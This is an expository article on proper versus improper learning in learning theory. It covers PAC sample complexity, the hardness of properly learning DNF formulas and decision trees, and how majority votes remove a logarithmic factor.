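# Proper and improper learning: what it costs to require an answer from the hypothesis class

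## What proper and improper learners are

In machine learning theory, a learner is an algorithm that takes examples and returns a rule for predicting new ones. Each learning problem comes with a hypothesis class H, which is a set of candidate rules. A proper learner must return a rule from H, while an improper learner may return any rule it can compute. Both are judged by how their rule compares with the best one in H.

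Requiring a learner to return a rule from H can make learning harder, even though the learner only has to match the best rule in H. Data and time are limited, and a rule outside H is sometimes easier to find, or safer to return while many members of H still fit the data. The requirement makes no difference for some classes, but for others no proper learner succeeds at all.

### Examples, errors and guarantees

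Suppose an engineer tests a component at various temperatures. Each test yields an example (x, y), where x is the temperature and the label y is 1 if the component works and 0 if it fails. The temperatures come independently from a distribution D that the engineer does not know. The hypothesis class is the set of threshold rules h_a, one for each number a, where h_a predicts 1 when x is below a and 0 otherwise.

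The error of a rule is the probability that it mispredicts a fresh example from D. The learner cannot compute this without knowing D, so it uses the training error, the fraction of its own examples that the rule gets wrong. It also cannot be certain of achieving a small error, since by bad luck every test might fall on the same temperature. The usual guarantee is therefore that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the examples. Leslie Valiant introduced this model in 1984. It is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where "approximately" refers to the error allowed by ε and "probably" to the chance of failure allowed by δ. The sample complexity of a class is the smallest number of examples that is enough to meet the guarantee for every distribution.

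A problem is realizable if some member of H makes no errors, which here means that the component has a single cut-off temperature a*. The obvious strategy is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is proper because it returns a member of H with the smallest training error. On thresholds, it can pick any cut-off between the hottest success and the coolest failure in the sample.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) works out how many examples this takes. The proof uses two intervals that each carry probability ε, one just below a* and one just above it. The error of the chosen cut-off can exceed ε only if the sample missed one of these intervals. All m tests miss a given interval with probability (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so the chance of missing at least one of the two is at most 2e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ once m reaches log(2/δ)/ε. For an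 error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, 106 tests are enough.

There are infinitely many thresholds, so the size of the class cannot explain why so few examples suffice. The number of examples needed depends on how flexibly the class can label points, which is measured by the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). This is the largest number d for which the class can label some set of d points in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but given two points, no threshold can label the lower one 0 and the higher one 1, so thresholds have VC dimension 1. Intervals on a line have dimension 2, and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have dimension 4.

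If a class can label some set of 2m points in every way, then m examples from that set give no information about the labels of the unseen points. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this to prove that for any learner there is a realizable problem on those points where, with probability at least 1/7, its error is at least 1/8. The proof does not restrict what the learner may return, so even an improper learner cannot learn a class of infinite VC dimension. When the dimension is finite, ERM succeeds given enough examples. With two labels, proper and improper learners can therefore learn exactly the same classes in this basic model and can differ only in the effort they need.

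Suppose the component also fails in the cold and works only between 10 and 60 degrees, and that 10% of the tests fall below that range, 60% inside it and 30% above. No threshold is then right everywhere. The best one, at 60 degrees, is wrong on the coldest 10% of tests. This setting is called misspecified, or agnostic. H need not contain a perfect predictor, so the learner is compared with the best member of H. The learner's excess risk is its expected loss minus that of the best member, where a loss is any numerical penalty for a bad prediction (here 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise).

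Misspecified problems usually need more data, because the learner has to compare imperfect rules instead of discarding every rule that errs once. For a class of 1,000 rules, with the same 5% and 99% as before, the textbook's upper bounds for ERM are 231 examples in the realizable case and 9,765 in the misspecified one. The increase comes from replacing 1/ε with 1/ε².

### One benchmark, different outputs

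Proper and improper learners both have to satisfy the same inequality, with high probability:

error of the output ≤ (smallest error in H) + ε

For the engineer, that means an error of at most 10% plus ε. An improper learner could return the interval from 10 to 60 degrees and make no errors, but it isn't required to be that accurate.

Improper learning lets the learner output functions outside the class but still compares it only with the best function in the class. Enlarging the class would also change the comparison. If the engineer replaced thresholds with the set of all functions, the learner would have to compete with the best function of any kind, and no learner can guarantee that on an infinite domain. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prefer the term "representation independent" and remark that there is nothing improper about such learning. Some authors also use two classes instead of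 one. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, separates the concept class, which contains the true rule, from the hypothesis space that the algorithm searches, and calls learning proper when the space lies inside the concept class.

A learner can combine members of H into a predictor in several ways, which fall between using a single member and using an arbitrary function. Suppose the learner has narrowed its choice to thresholds at 50, 56 and 60 degrees and gives them equal weight.

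| What the learner returns | Prediction at 58 degrees | Is it a member of H? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed member, say the threshold at 56 | 0 | Yes |
| One member, drawn at random and then kept | 1 with probability 1/3, then the same answer every time | Yes |
| A mixture that draws a member afresh for each input | 1 on about a third of the occasions | No |
| A vote or an average | Vote: 0. Average: 1/3 | Vote: yes, in this case. Average: no |

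The majority vote is in the class only because a majority of thresholds is always a threshold, the middle one. A majority of intervals may not be an interval. For example, the majority of the intervals from 0 to 2, from 4 to 6 and from 0 to 6 predicts 1 on the first two and 0 between them, which no single interval does. Even so, a vote among a few classifiers from the class stays close to it. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) studies one of the simplest cases, in which the learner splits its sample into three blocks, trains one classifier on each and takes their majority vote.

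A learner that draws one rule at random and keeps it has the same average error as a learner that draws a new rule for each input, but not the same guarantee. Suppose there are ten rules, nine of them perfect and one wrong half the time. The learner that keeps its rule has a one in ten chance of ending up with an error of 50%. The learner that draws a new rule for each input always has an error of 5%. If the target is at most 5% error with 99% confidence, only the second learner meets it.

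A deterministic predictor can also be improper. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) describes a way to make a mixture deterministic on a finite domain. The method randomly draws a member of the mixture separately for each input and permanently records that member's label. The resulting function has the same expected error as the mixture on any one distribution, but it usually lies outside H because it combines labels from many members. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) contains a coarser version that makes one random choice for each region of the input space.

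Authors disagree about which of these outputs count as proper. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) allows the algorithm to use randomness but requires its output to be an element of the class. A hypothesis drawn at random and kept is therefore proper, but a mixture is not. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, are more permissive. In each round, their learner announces a probability distribution over H and suffers a loss equal to the probability that a hypothesis drawn from it errs. They call this the standard proper model for online learning, and they allow randomness because a deterministic proper learner can be forced into a mistake in every round, even on very simple classes.

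*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite convention and counts randomized draws from H as improper. It studies learners that must do well on several data distributions at once, and its result on the "necessity of improper learning" compares randomized draws from H with deterministic members of H. A reader who took "improper" in Chase and Mehalel's sense would misread this result, because the successful learner only ever draws from H. Under the literal definition, a learner that draws one hypothesis from H and keeps it is proper, while one that outputs a mixture is not. Theorems that use another convention have to be read with that convention in mind.

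### What the restriction can cost

The most familiar drawback of requiring an answer from H is longer computing time. ERM searches through H, and that search can be hard even when there are plenty of examples. A larger set of rules may be easier to search, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates with certain Boolean formulas (ORs of a fixed number of ANDs), but it can require more examples.

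A proper learner may also need more examples than an improper one, even with unlimited computing power. With two labels, it needs more by at most a factor logarithmic in 1/ε, as Bousquet and colleagues note. With unlimited labels, proper learning can be impossible even when improper learning is possible. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) gives an example of such a class.

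Proper and improper learners also differ in the lowest error they can reach. No threshold has an error below 10% on the component that fails in the cold, however much data or computing time the learner has. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this minimum the approximation error, and they call the additional error from using a finite sample to choose a hypothesis the estimation error. A proper learner can reduce only the estimation error, while an improper learner can in principle achieve a total error below the approximation error. However, the usual guarantee is only that an improper learner will come close to the approximation error, and a carelessly chosen richer output may overfit and do worse.

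These requirements need to be analyzed separately because a result about one implies little about the others. Valiant's original definition required both a modest number of examples and a modest running time. Much of the later theory leaves out running time, so a proof that a class is properly learnable may not provide a practical algorithm.

### Why anyone insists on a member of the class

A rule from outside the hypothesis class is sometimes useless. Chase and Mehalel mention classes that list the feasible decisions in a problem or the moves open to a player in a repeated game. A predictor from outside such a class may not correspond to any available decision or move.

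*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with rankings. A learner has to recover an order over several items, and each correction shows it a pair it has put in the wrong order. An efficient improper strategy keeps all the rankings that fit the corrections so far and predicts the order of each pair by majority vote. Suppose three rankings remain: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. The majority puts A over B, B over C and C over A. Each prediction is reasonable alone, but together they form a cycle, so a user who asked for a ranking does not get one.

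The other reasons are more practical. Braverman and colleagues point out that engineers often update a system by changing the parameters of a fixed architecture, which keeps every new version inside one class. Improper learners can also produce predictors that take more compute to evaluate, since a vote among many large models requires running all of them on each query. And in a linear model, a reader can use the size of the coefficients to see which features matter, while a blend of other predictors may obscure this.

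How much these reasons matter depends on the output. A vote among three small models takes little memory and computation. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) shows that for online prediction, a vote among a limited number of members can come within a constant factor of the best possible number of mistakes, where the class determines how many members are needed. Small votes help with size but not with the ranking, because even three voters can produce a cycle.

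### The vocabulary of imitation

The same choice arises when the learner has to act instead of label. In imitation learning, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it, an agent passes through a series of states, such as the positions of a car on a road, and takes an action in each. A policy maps each state to an action or to a distribution over actions, and the horizon H is the number of steps in one episode. The learner sees recordings of an expert and assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a known expert class Π, which is realizability again. Behavior cloning treats the recordings as labeled examples and fits a policy from Π to them by supervised learning, so in its usual form it is a proper learner. The learned policy is judged by its execution error, which is how much worse it does than the expert when it acts for itself. *Learning to Answer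 from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) models a system that gives one answer to one question, so the horizon is a single step and the answer has no effect on the next question. Over a longer horizon, each action helps determine the next state. A cloned driver that steers slightly too far right soon sees the road from the shoulder, a view the expert's recordings may not contain, and its next action may be worse.

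## Computing time: when finding a member of the class is the hard part

A proper learner with unlimited time could compare every member of a finite class with its data and return one that fits. Most classes are too large for that, so a practical learner needs a faster search. In 1988 Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant showed that, under a standard assumption about computation, some very simple classes have no fast search. An improper learner can still learn several of these classes quickly by searching a larger class.

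### Three terms or many clauses

Suppose a bank flags card payments by the following rule, where each word stands for a yes-or-no variable:

(foreign and large) or (night and not registered) or stolen

A literal is a variable or its negation, and a term is an AND of literals. A 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula is an OR of at most three terms of any length. A 3-CNF (conjunctive normal form) formula is an AND of any number of clauses, each of which is an OR of at most three literals.

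Every 3-term DNF is also a 3-CNF, because "or" distributes over "and" much as multiplication distributes over addition. Picking one literal from each term in every possible way turns the bank's rule into four clauses:

(foreign or night or stolen) and (foreign or not registered or stolen) and (large or night or stolen) and (large or not registered or stolen)

The two forms always agree. If some term is true, all its literals are true, and every clause is true because it contains one of them. If all three terms are false, each has a false literal, and the clause made of those three literals is false.

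Valiant's 1984 paper already contained a learning algorithm that exploits this, as Servedio (2025) describes in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The learner starts with the AND of all clauses of at most three literals over the n variables, then deletes each clause that is false on any positive example (one with label 1). For instance, if a flagged payment was foreign and large, but made in the daytime with a card not reported stolen, the learner deletes the clause (night or stolen).

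In the realizable case, the surviving clauses fit every example. The learner never deletes a clause of the true rule, because it is true on every positive example. On a negative example, at least one clause of the true rule is false, so the AND of the surviving clauses is false too. There are at most (2n)^3 clauses, so the procedure runs in polynomial time, that is, in time at most a fixed power of the input size. It is a proper learner for 3-CNF but an improper one for 3-term DNF, since its output often has too many clauses to be rewritten with three terms.

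The faster learner needs more data. According to a standard bound that Servedio gives, a learner that always finds a rule consistent with its data in a finite class H needs at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. With n = 20, a term can include each variable, include its negation or omit it, so there are at most 3^60 three-term formulas, and ln|H| is about 66. There are up to 40^3 = 64,000 clauses, and a 3-CNF may include or omit each one, so ln|H| for 3-CNF is about 44,000. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, the bound is 1,411 examples for a learner that returns a 3-term DNF and about 887,000 for one that returns a 3-CNF.

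The 3-CNF figure is too high because the count of 64,000 includes the same clause several times with its literals in different orders. Counting each clause once leaves 9,920 clauses and about 138,000 examples, still nearly a hundred times as many as for 3-term DNF. The gap widens as n grows, since the logarithm of the class size is proportional to n for 3-term DNF and to n^3 for 3-CNF. But a proper learner that tried every 3-term DNF formula would have to check up to 4 × 10^28 of them even at n = 20.

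Nobody has proved that a fast learner needs this many examples. Servedio notes that learning all k-CNF formulas requires a number of examples that grows like n to a power proportional to k, but the argument does not apply to k-term DNF. A faster algorithm that uses fewer examples may exist for k-term DNF, although for constant k nobody has improved on the n^O(k) running time achieved in 1984.

### Coloring a graph with a learner

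The hardness of proper learning comes from the hardness of graph 3-coloring, the problem of giving each vertex of a graph one of three colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for finding such a coloring would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Servedio sketches the reduction, which turns a graph into a list of examples with one variable per vertex. Each vertex i gives a positive example in which only x_i is 0, and each edge between i and j gives a negative example in which only x_i and x_j are 0. Some 3-term DNF fits every example if and only if the graph has a 3-coloring.

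Suppose the graph has a coloring in red, green and blue. The red term is the AND of the variables of all vertices that are not red, and the green and blue terms are defined the same way. The example for a red vertex makes the red term true, because its only 0 is on a variable that the red term omits. An edge example has 0s at two vertices of different colors. At least one of them is not red, so the red term is false, and the green and blue terms are false for the same reason.

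If some 3-term DNF fits the list, we can color each vertex by a term that is true on its example. If an edge joined vertices i and j of the same color, that color's term would be true both when only x_i is 0 and when only x_j is 0. The term could not contain x_i, x_j or any negated variable, so it would also be true on the edge's negative example. This would contradict the assumption that the formula fits the list.

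We could therefore use a fast proper learner to color graphs. We give it random examples from the list and set ε below one over the length of the list, so that even one mistake would exceed the allowed error. If the graph has a 3-coloring, the learner will probably return a formula that fits the whole list, and we can read a coloring off that formula. If the graph has no 3-coloring, checking the formula against the list will always reveal a mistake, so the method never reports a coloring that does not exist. RP is the class of problems that have fast randomized algorithms with this kind of one-sided error, so a fast proper learner for 3-term DNF would imply RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

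Letting the learner use a few extra terms does not help much. Pitt and Valiant showed that for k of at least 4, learning k-term DNF remains hard even if the learner may return a DNF with up to 2k − 3 terms. Servedio also cites a 2008 result that, unless RP = NP, no efficient learner that returns k-term DNFs can guarantee accuracy of even 1/2 + 1/k on targets with only two terms, for any constant k. The 3-CNF learner succeeds because it returns a rule of a different form.

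Linear classifiers show the same effect. A halfspace is a rule that predicts 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, point out that halfspaces with all weights equal to 0 or 1 are hard to learn properly, while the class of all halfspaces is easy. An improper learner for the restricted class can therefore run an efficient proper learner for all halfspaces, such as a support vector machine.

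### Small decision trees

People often want a decision tree itself, because a small tree is easy to read. A decision tree tests one variable at each internal node, follows the branch that matches the variable's value, and outputs the label at the leaf it reaches. If the class consists of trees of size at most s, a proper learner must return a tree within that limit.

*Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) reviews earlier work on this problem. The hardness result for proper learning from random examples goes back to an unpublished manuscript by Dana Angluin. The simplest proper algorithm draws O(s log n) examples and searches for a tree of size s that fits them, which takes time 2^O(n). In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler found a method that takes only n^O(log s) time, but its tree can have size n^Ω(log s). Authors call this method "weakly proper"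 because it still outputs a tree, though the tree may be far too large to belong to the class or to be readable. Koch and colleagues report that nobody had reduced the tree's size for learning from random examples since 1989.

A learner with queries can choose any input and ask for its label. For example, an engineer who wants to replace an accurate but opaque model with a small tree can query the model. Queries help greatly when inputs are uniformly distributed. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) describes a 2022 algorithm for that case with running time (s/ε)^O(log log(s/ε)), which is nearly polynomial. The algorithm works because one can prune any tree until every remaining node tests a variable with substantial influence on the output.

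Koch and colleagues proved that for arbitrary distributions the problem is NP-hard even with queries. Earlier proofs built the target rule out of the solution to a hard covering problem. That fails with queries, because answering them would require knowing the solution. The new proof uses the problem of finding a graph's smallest vertex cover, the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. The target rule takes a set of marked vertices and outputs 1 if they are exactly the two ends of an edge. Anyone who has the graph can answer queries about this rule, but the size of the smallest tree that computes it depends on the size of the smallest vertex cover.

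For a graph with n vertices and m edges, a cover of size k gives a tree of size at most k + m + mn. If every cover has at least k′ vertices, every tree has size at least k′ + m. The term mn is much larger than the difference between k and k′, so the proof uses an amplified rule that multiplies k + m and k′ + m by a large factor but leaves mn unchanged. Any tree that agrees with this rule on a certain small set of inputs must already be large, so a learner cannot succeed with a small tree that is only approximately right. The final theorem holds for a constant error ε, even for a learner that receives a full description of the target and the distribution.

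Later work shows that some of the obvious compromises are also hard. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness to learners that can make queries and may return a tree larger than the target by a constant factor. *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (2025) transfers hardness results to improving an existing tree by local changes, such as exchanging the tests at some of its nodes.

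### Why these proofs do not bind an improper learner

A graph of four vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge has no 3-coloring, so no 3-term DNF fits its four positive and six negative examples. However, the AND of the six clauses (x_i or x_j), one for each edge, fits them all. A vertex example contains a single 0, which leaves every clause true, and an edge example makes the clause for that edge false. The same construction works for every graph, so a learner that can return such formulas may succeed whether or not the graph has a 3-coloring, and we can't use its success to decide whether one exists.

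Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, explain the general obstacle to proving that improper learning is hard. Proofs of proper hardness usually show that it is NP-hard to tell a realizable sample from an unrealizable one. A proper learner would solve that problem, because no member of the class fits an unrealizable sample, but an improper learner might fit both kinds of sample. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that standard reductions cannot derive improper hardness from NP-hardness unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

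Blanc and colleagues found a way around this barrier for learners with few examples. They use the satisfiability problem (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Each rule in their class corresponds to one formula, and each input specifies a formula and a position. If the input specifies the rule's own formula, the label is the bit at that position in an error-correcting encoding of the formula's first satisfying assignment. All other labels are 0.

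The class has VC dimension 1. A learner with unlimited time needs only a constant number of examples, since one example with label 1 reveals the formula and the learner can then find the assignment by brute force. A learner with on the order of n examples is fast because it can read most of the encoded bits from the data, so extra data replaces a hard search, as with 3-CNF. With only about log n examples, no learner is fast unless RP = NP, even if it may return a hypothesis outside the class. One could use such a fast learner to solve SAT by running it on every possible labeling of the examples and checking whether any output decodes to a satisfying assignment. This works for about log n examples because they have only polynomially many labelings, but n examples would have 2^n, which is too many to try.

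### Ruling out every kind of output

Researchers assume more than RP ≠ NP to show that a class is hard for improper learners given any polynomial number of examples. Daniely and colleagues replace arbitrary unrealizable samples with random ones, and a counting argument shows why this works.

A learner's output depends only on the examples it reads and its own random bits. If these total 1,000 bits, it has at most 2^1,000 possible outputs. Suppose a sample has 16,000 examples labeled by fair coin flips. Any fixed predictor has an error of 25% or less on this sample with probability at most 2^(−2,000), so the chance that any of the possible outputs does is at most 2^(−1,000). On a realizable sample, a successful learner would usually get below 25%. Running the learner on a sample and measuring its output's error there would therefore distinguish realizable samples from random ones. If no efficient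 algorithm can distinguish them, no efficient learner exists, proper or improper. The sample must be larger than what the learner reads, so the two kinds must remain hard to distinguish for samples of any polynomial size.

The difficulty of that distinction is an assumption. Daniely and colleagues took theirs from constraint satisfaction, where the task is to find an assignment that satisfies every constraint in a list. A long random list almost certainly has no such assignment, but it may be hard to tell apart from a list that has one. In 2002 Uriel Feige conjectured that this is hard for random 3-SAT, in which every constraint is an OR of three literals. Daniely and colleagues assumed a much stronger version, with other kinds of constraints and longer lists, and derived from it that DNF formulas, intersections of a growing number of halfspaces, and some other classes are hard to learn.

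Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer soon found an efficient algorithm for the constraint problem, which showed that the stronger assumption was false. The counting argument did not depend on that assumption, and later authors reused the method with others. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Servedio and Vardi, 2026) reviews these results and others that rely on cryptography. In the table, a local pseudorandom generator is a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, with each output bit depending on only a few input bits. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of distinguishing noisy linear equations that share a hidden solution from random equations.

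| Year | Class that is hard to learn, whatever the output | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Intersections of n^c halfspaces, for any constant c > 0 | LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm |
| 2010 | Functions of O(log n) out of n variables | A dense-subgraph problem is hard and local pseudorandom generators exist |
| 2016 | DNF with more than order log n terms | Random K-SAT is hard to refute for large K |
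| 2016 | One halfspace, when even the best one makes some errors | Random K-XOR is hard to refute |
| 2021 | DNF with any growing number of terms | Local pseudorandom generators with polynomial stretch exist |
| 2026 | Decision trees with at most n leaves | LWE has no subexponential algorithm of a specified speed |

Valiant's algorithm makes improper learning of DNF fast for any constant number of terms. The 2021 result nearly matches that limit, since under its assumption improper learning is no longer fast once the number of terms grows with n. All these hardness results must be conditional, because if P = NP, a learner could efficiently find a consistent member of any reasonable class, and even proper learning would be easy.

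Vardi's proof for decision trees builds on an idea of Kearns and Valiant. Anyone can use a public key to encrypt bits they choose, and each ciphertext paired with its bit is a labeled example of the decryption rule. A learner that predicted well from these examples could decrypt new messages. Ordinary decryption depends on too much of the ciphertext for a small tree to compute it, so Vardi splits the secret key into blocks and expands the ciphertext into tables. Each table lists what every possible value of a block would contribute to the decryption. Anyone can compute the tables without the secret key, which determines only which entry to read in each table. Decryption then depends on few variables, so a small tree can compute it.

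If solving LWE in dimension d takes time exponential in d, then no learner for trees of up to n leaves, whatever it returns, can run in time n^o(log n/(log log n)^2). Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm takes n^O(log n) for trees of this size, so under this assumption improper learners can't be much faster. If the learner must return a tree no larger than the target, the best known time rises to 2^O(n). Vardi leaves open whether the lower bound also holds for uniformly distributed inputs or for much smaller trees.

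## Binary classification: a logarithmic factor and when it disappears

The number of examples a learner needs matters even when computing time is unlimited. In realizable problems with two labels, the best improper learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε. For some classes, every proper learner needs more, by a factor of about log(1/ε), but for others, a well-chosen proper learner does as well as any improper one.

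### Bounds with and without the logarithm

For a class of VC dimension d, any ERM meets the PAC guarantee with a number of examples of order

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

where "order" means that constant factors are ignored. This bound goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and to Blumer and colleagues in 1989. In 2016 Steve Hanneke published an improper learner that needs only order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

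The logarithm in the first bound comes from ruling out every bad hypothesis at once. A single hypothesis with error ε fits all m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). But a class of VC dimension d can label m points in as many as (em/d)^d ways, so the bound multiplies this probability by the number of labelings. The product becomes small only when m reaches about d log(1/ε)/ε.

No learner, proper or improper, can improve on the second bound by more than a constant factor. The class can label some set of d points in every possible way, so the learner can only guess the labels of those it has not seen. If the d points share a total probability of a few times ε, seeing a good share of them takes order d/ε examples. The term log(1/δ)/ε comes from the chance that the sample misses an event of probability ε.

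The difference is modest in practice. The natural logarithm of 1/ε is about 7 at an error of 0.1% and about 14 at an error of one in a million. The difference is also specific to the realizable setting. Hanneke and Xu (2025) point out in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* that ERM already has the best possible order in the worst misspecified case.

The first bound covers every ERM, including one that always picks the worst hypothesis that fits the data. Hanneke showed that all ERMs avoid the logarithm only if the class has a finite star number. The star number is the size of the largest set of labeled points that some hypothesis in the class fits, and that some hypothesis in the class still fits after any one label is flipped. Halfspaces in the plane have an infinite star number because, for any number of points on a circle, one halfspace can label them all 0 and another can label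 any single point 1 and the rest 0. Some ERM for halfspaces therefore incurs the logarithm, but a more careful choice among the halfspaces that fit the data may avoid it.

### The coupon collector

For some classes, no proper learner is good enough. Nayak and Sinha (2024), in *Proper versus Improper Quantum PAC Learning*, describe a folklore example with n+1 points, where each hypothesis labels exactly one point 0 and the other n points 1. The VC dimension is 1, because no hypothesis labels two points 0. Suppose the distribution is uniform on the n points that the target labels 1, so the point labeled 0 never appears, and let ε be 1/(2n).

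A proper learner then has to identify the missing point, because any other hypothesis mislabels a point of probability 1/n, which is twice the allowed error. It can do so only by elimination, as in the coupon collector problem, where the last few coupons take the longest to collect. After m draws, about n·e^(−m/n) of the n points remain unseen, and this number falls below 1 only when m exceeds n ln n.

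If K such points are still unseen after m examples, the learner has K+1 equally likely candidates for the missing point and guesses correctly with probability 1/(K+1). For large n, K is approximately Poisson with mean λ = n·e^(−m/n), so the learner's overall chance of guessing correctly is about (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. This chance reaches 95% when λ is about 0.104, which takes about n(ln n + 2.27) examples.

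An improper learner can label every point 1 until it sees an example labeled 0, then return the target. On this distribution it never makes a mistake. On any other, its error exceeds ε only if the point labeled 0 has probability above ε and none of the m examples is that point, which happens with probability at most e^(−εm). So ln(20)/ε examples, or about 6n, are enough for 95% confidence on any distribution.

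| n | Proper learner needs at least | Improper learner needs at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 9,200 | about 6,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | about 16 million | about 6 million | 2.7 |

The gap grows very slowly with n. A proper learner would need ten times as many examples as the improper one only when n reached about 10^25. The result generalizes to any VC dimension d. There are classes of that dimension on which every proper learner needs order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, so on those classes it does no better than an arbitrary ERM.

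The separation depends on the kind of example the learner receives. In quantum learning, each example is a superposition of all the points the distribution covers, and the learner chooses how to measure it. Nayak and Sinha describe an earlier algorithm that tests each example against the equal superposition of all n+1 points. When one point is missing, the test fails with probability 1/(n+1). If it fails, a further measurement gives the missing point with probability n/(n+1). About 3n quantum examples are therefore enough to identify the missing point with 95% confidence, without the logarithmic factor.

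Nayak and Sinha restored the gap by padding the problem, attaching to each point an arbitrary value from a large set. An ordinary learner ignores the padding, but a quantum learner can't use the earlier test because the examples for different missing points no longer resemble one common state. With enough padding, quantum examples are little more useful than ordinary ones. For every d of at least 5, padded classes of this kind separate proper from improper quantum learning by the same logarithmic factor.

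### How voting removes the logarithm

A majority vote among three ERMs, each trained on its own block of the data, could solve the coupon problem. If the three ERMs label three different points 0, each of those points still gets two votes for 1. The majority therefore labels every point 1, which is the safe labeling missing from the class.

A majority vote of three classifiers errs only where at least two of them err, so the method works if independently trained classifiers seldom err at the same place. Hans Simon showed in 2015 that this is true for every class of finite VC dimension. For example, suppose d = 10 and two ERMs are each trained on their own 10,000 examples. Ignoring constants and the confidence term, the general bound on the first ERM's error is (10/10,000) ln(1,000), or about 0.0069. If its error is that large, about 69 of the second ERM's examples fall in the region where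 the first one errs, and the second ERM labels all of them correctly. Applying the same bound inside that region gives the second ERM an error of (10/69) ln(6.9) there, or about 0.28. The probability that both err is therefore about 0.0019, which is the first bound with ln(1,000) replaced by ln(ln(1,000)).

Hanneke removed the rest of the logarithmic factor by applying the argument recursively. If each voter is itself an accurate majority vote, its error is already of order d/m. Then only a constant times d of the other voters' examples fall in the region where it errs, so the remaining logarithm is of a constant. The method requires many classifiers, about 1,500 for 10,000 examples, trained on subsamples with a carefully designed overlap.

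Researchers later looked for simpler votes with the same guarantee. In 2023 Kasper Green Larsen proved that bagging has it. Bagging, a popular method introduced by Leo Breiman in 1996, trains each classifier on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. The algorithm is simpler than Hanneke's, but the proof is harder and is built around Hanneke's analysis.

Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Majority-of-Three* that the majority vote of three ERMs trained on separate thirds of the data has expected error of order d/m, whereas a single ERM can be worse by a factor of log(m/d). Let p be the probability, over the draw of the training data, that an ERM errs at a given point. The vote errs only if at least two ERMs do, and two ERMs trained on separate thirds both err there with probability p². The points where p is about 2^(−i) have total probability at most of order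 i·2^i·d/m, because if they had more, the training data would include enough examples from that region to make an ERM err there less often. A single ERM's expected error in the region is therefore at most of order i·d/m, a bound that does not shrink as i grows. The bound for two ERMs erring together has another factor of 2^(−i), so its sum over all regions is of order d/m.

A small expected error does not guarantee a small error with high confidence. Aden-Ali and colleagues cite the one-inclusion graph algorithm, an older improper learner whose expected error is at most d/(m+1). On some problems, its error is at least of order d/(δm) with probability δ, so its high-probability guarantee is no better than the one its expected error implies. For the majority of three, they proved a high-probability bound with an additional factor of log log(min(m/d, 1/δ)) and conjectured that the factor was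 unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved this conjecture in June 2026 in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

| Vote, for m examples | Number of classifiers | Training data for each | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 2015 | 3 | The first third, the first two thirds, and everything | Optimal up to a log log factor |
| Hanneke, 2016 | About m^0.79 | At least half the examples, with a designed overlap | Optimal |
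| Bagging, 2023 | Order log(m/δ) | A constant fraction of m, drawn with replacement | Optimal |
| Majority of three | 3 | Separate thirds | Optimal in expectation (2024) and with high probability (2026) |

*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) gives the figures for the last three votes. Simon's version trains two of its voters on more data than the majority of three does, yet its guarantee is weaker. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that for some classes and some ERMs, no analysis can remove the log log factor, so in the worst case it helps more to train the voters on separate data than to give them more data.

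"Optimal" in these theorems means optimal up to a constant factor. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy bound the error by 10^7·(d + log(1/δ))/m, which drops below 1 only after more than ten million examples. The constant is probably far larger than necessary, but an engineer with 10,000 examples can't use the theorem to determine whether three voters will beat one.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) gives a particularly short proof for another majority vote. The learner trains an ERM on every subset of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions. If we remove each of the m examples in turn, train this learner on the rest, and test it on the removed example, at most 60d of the m tests fail, however large m is.

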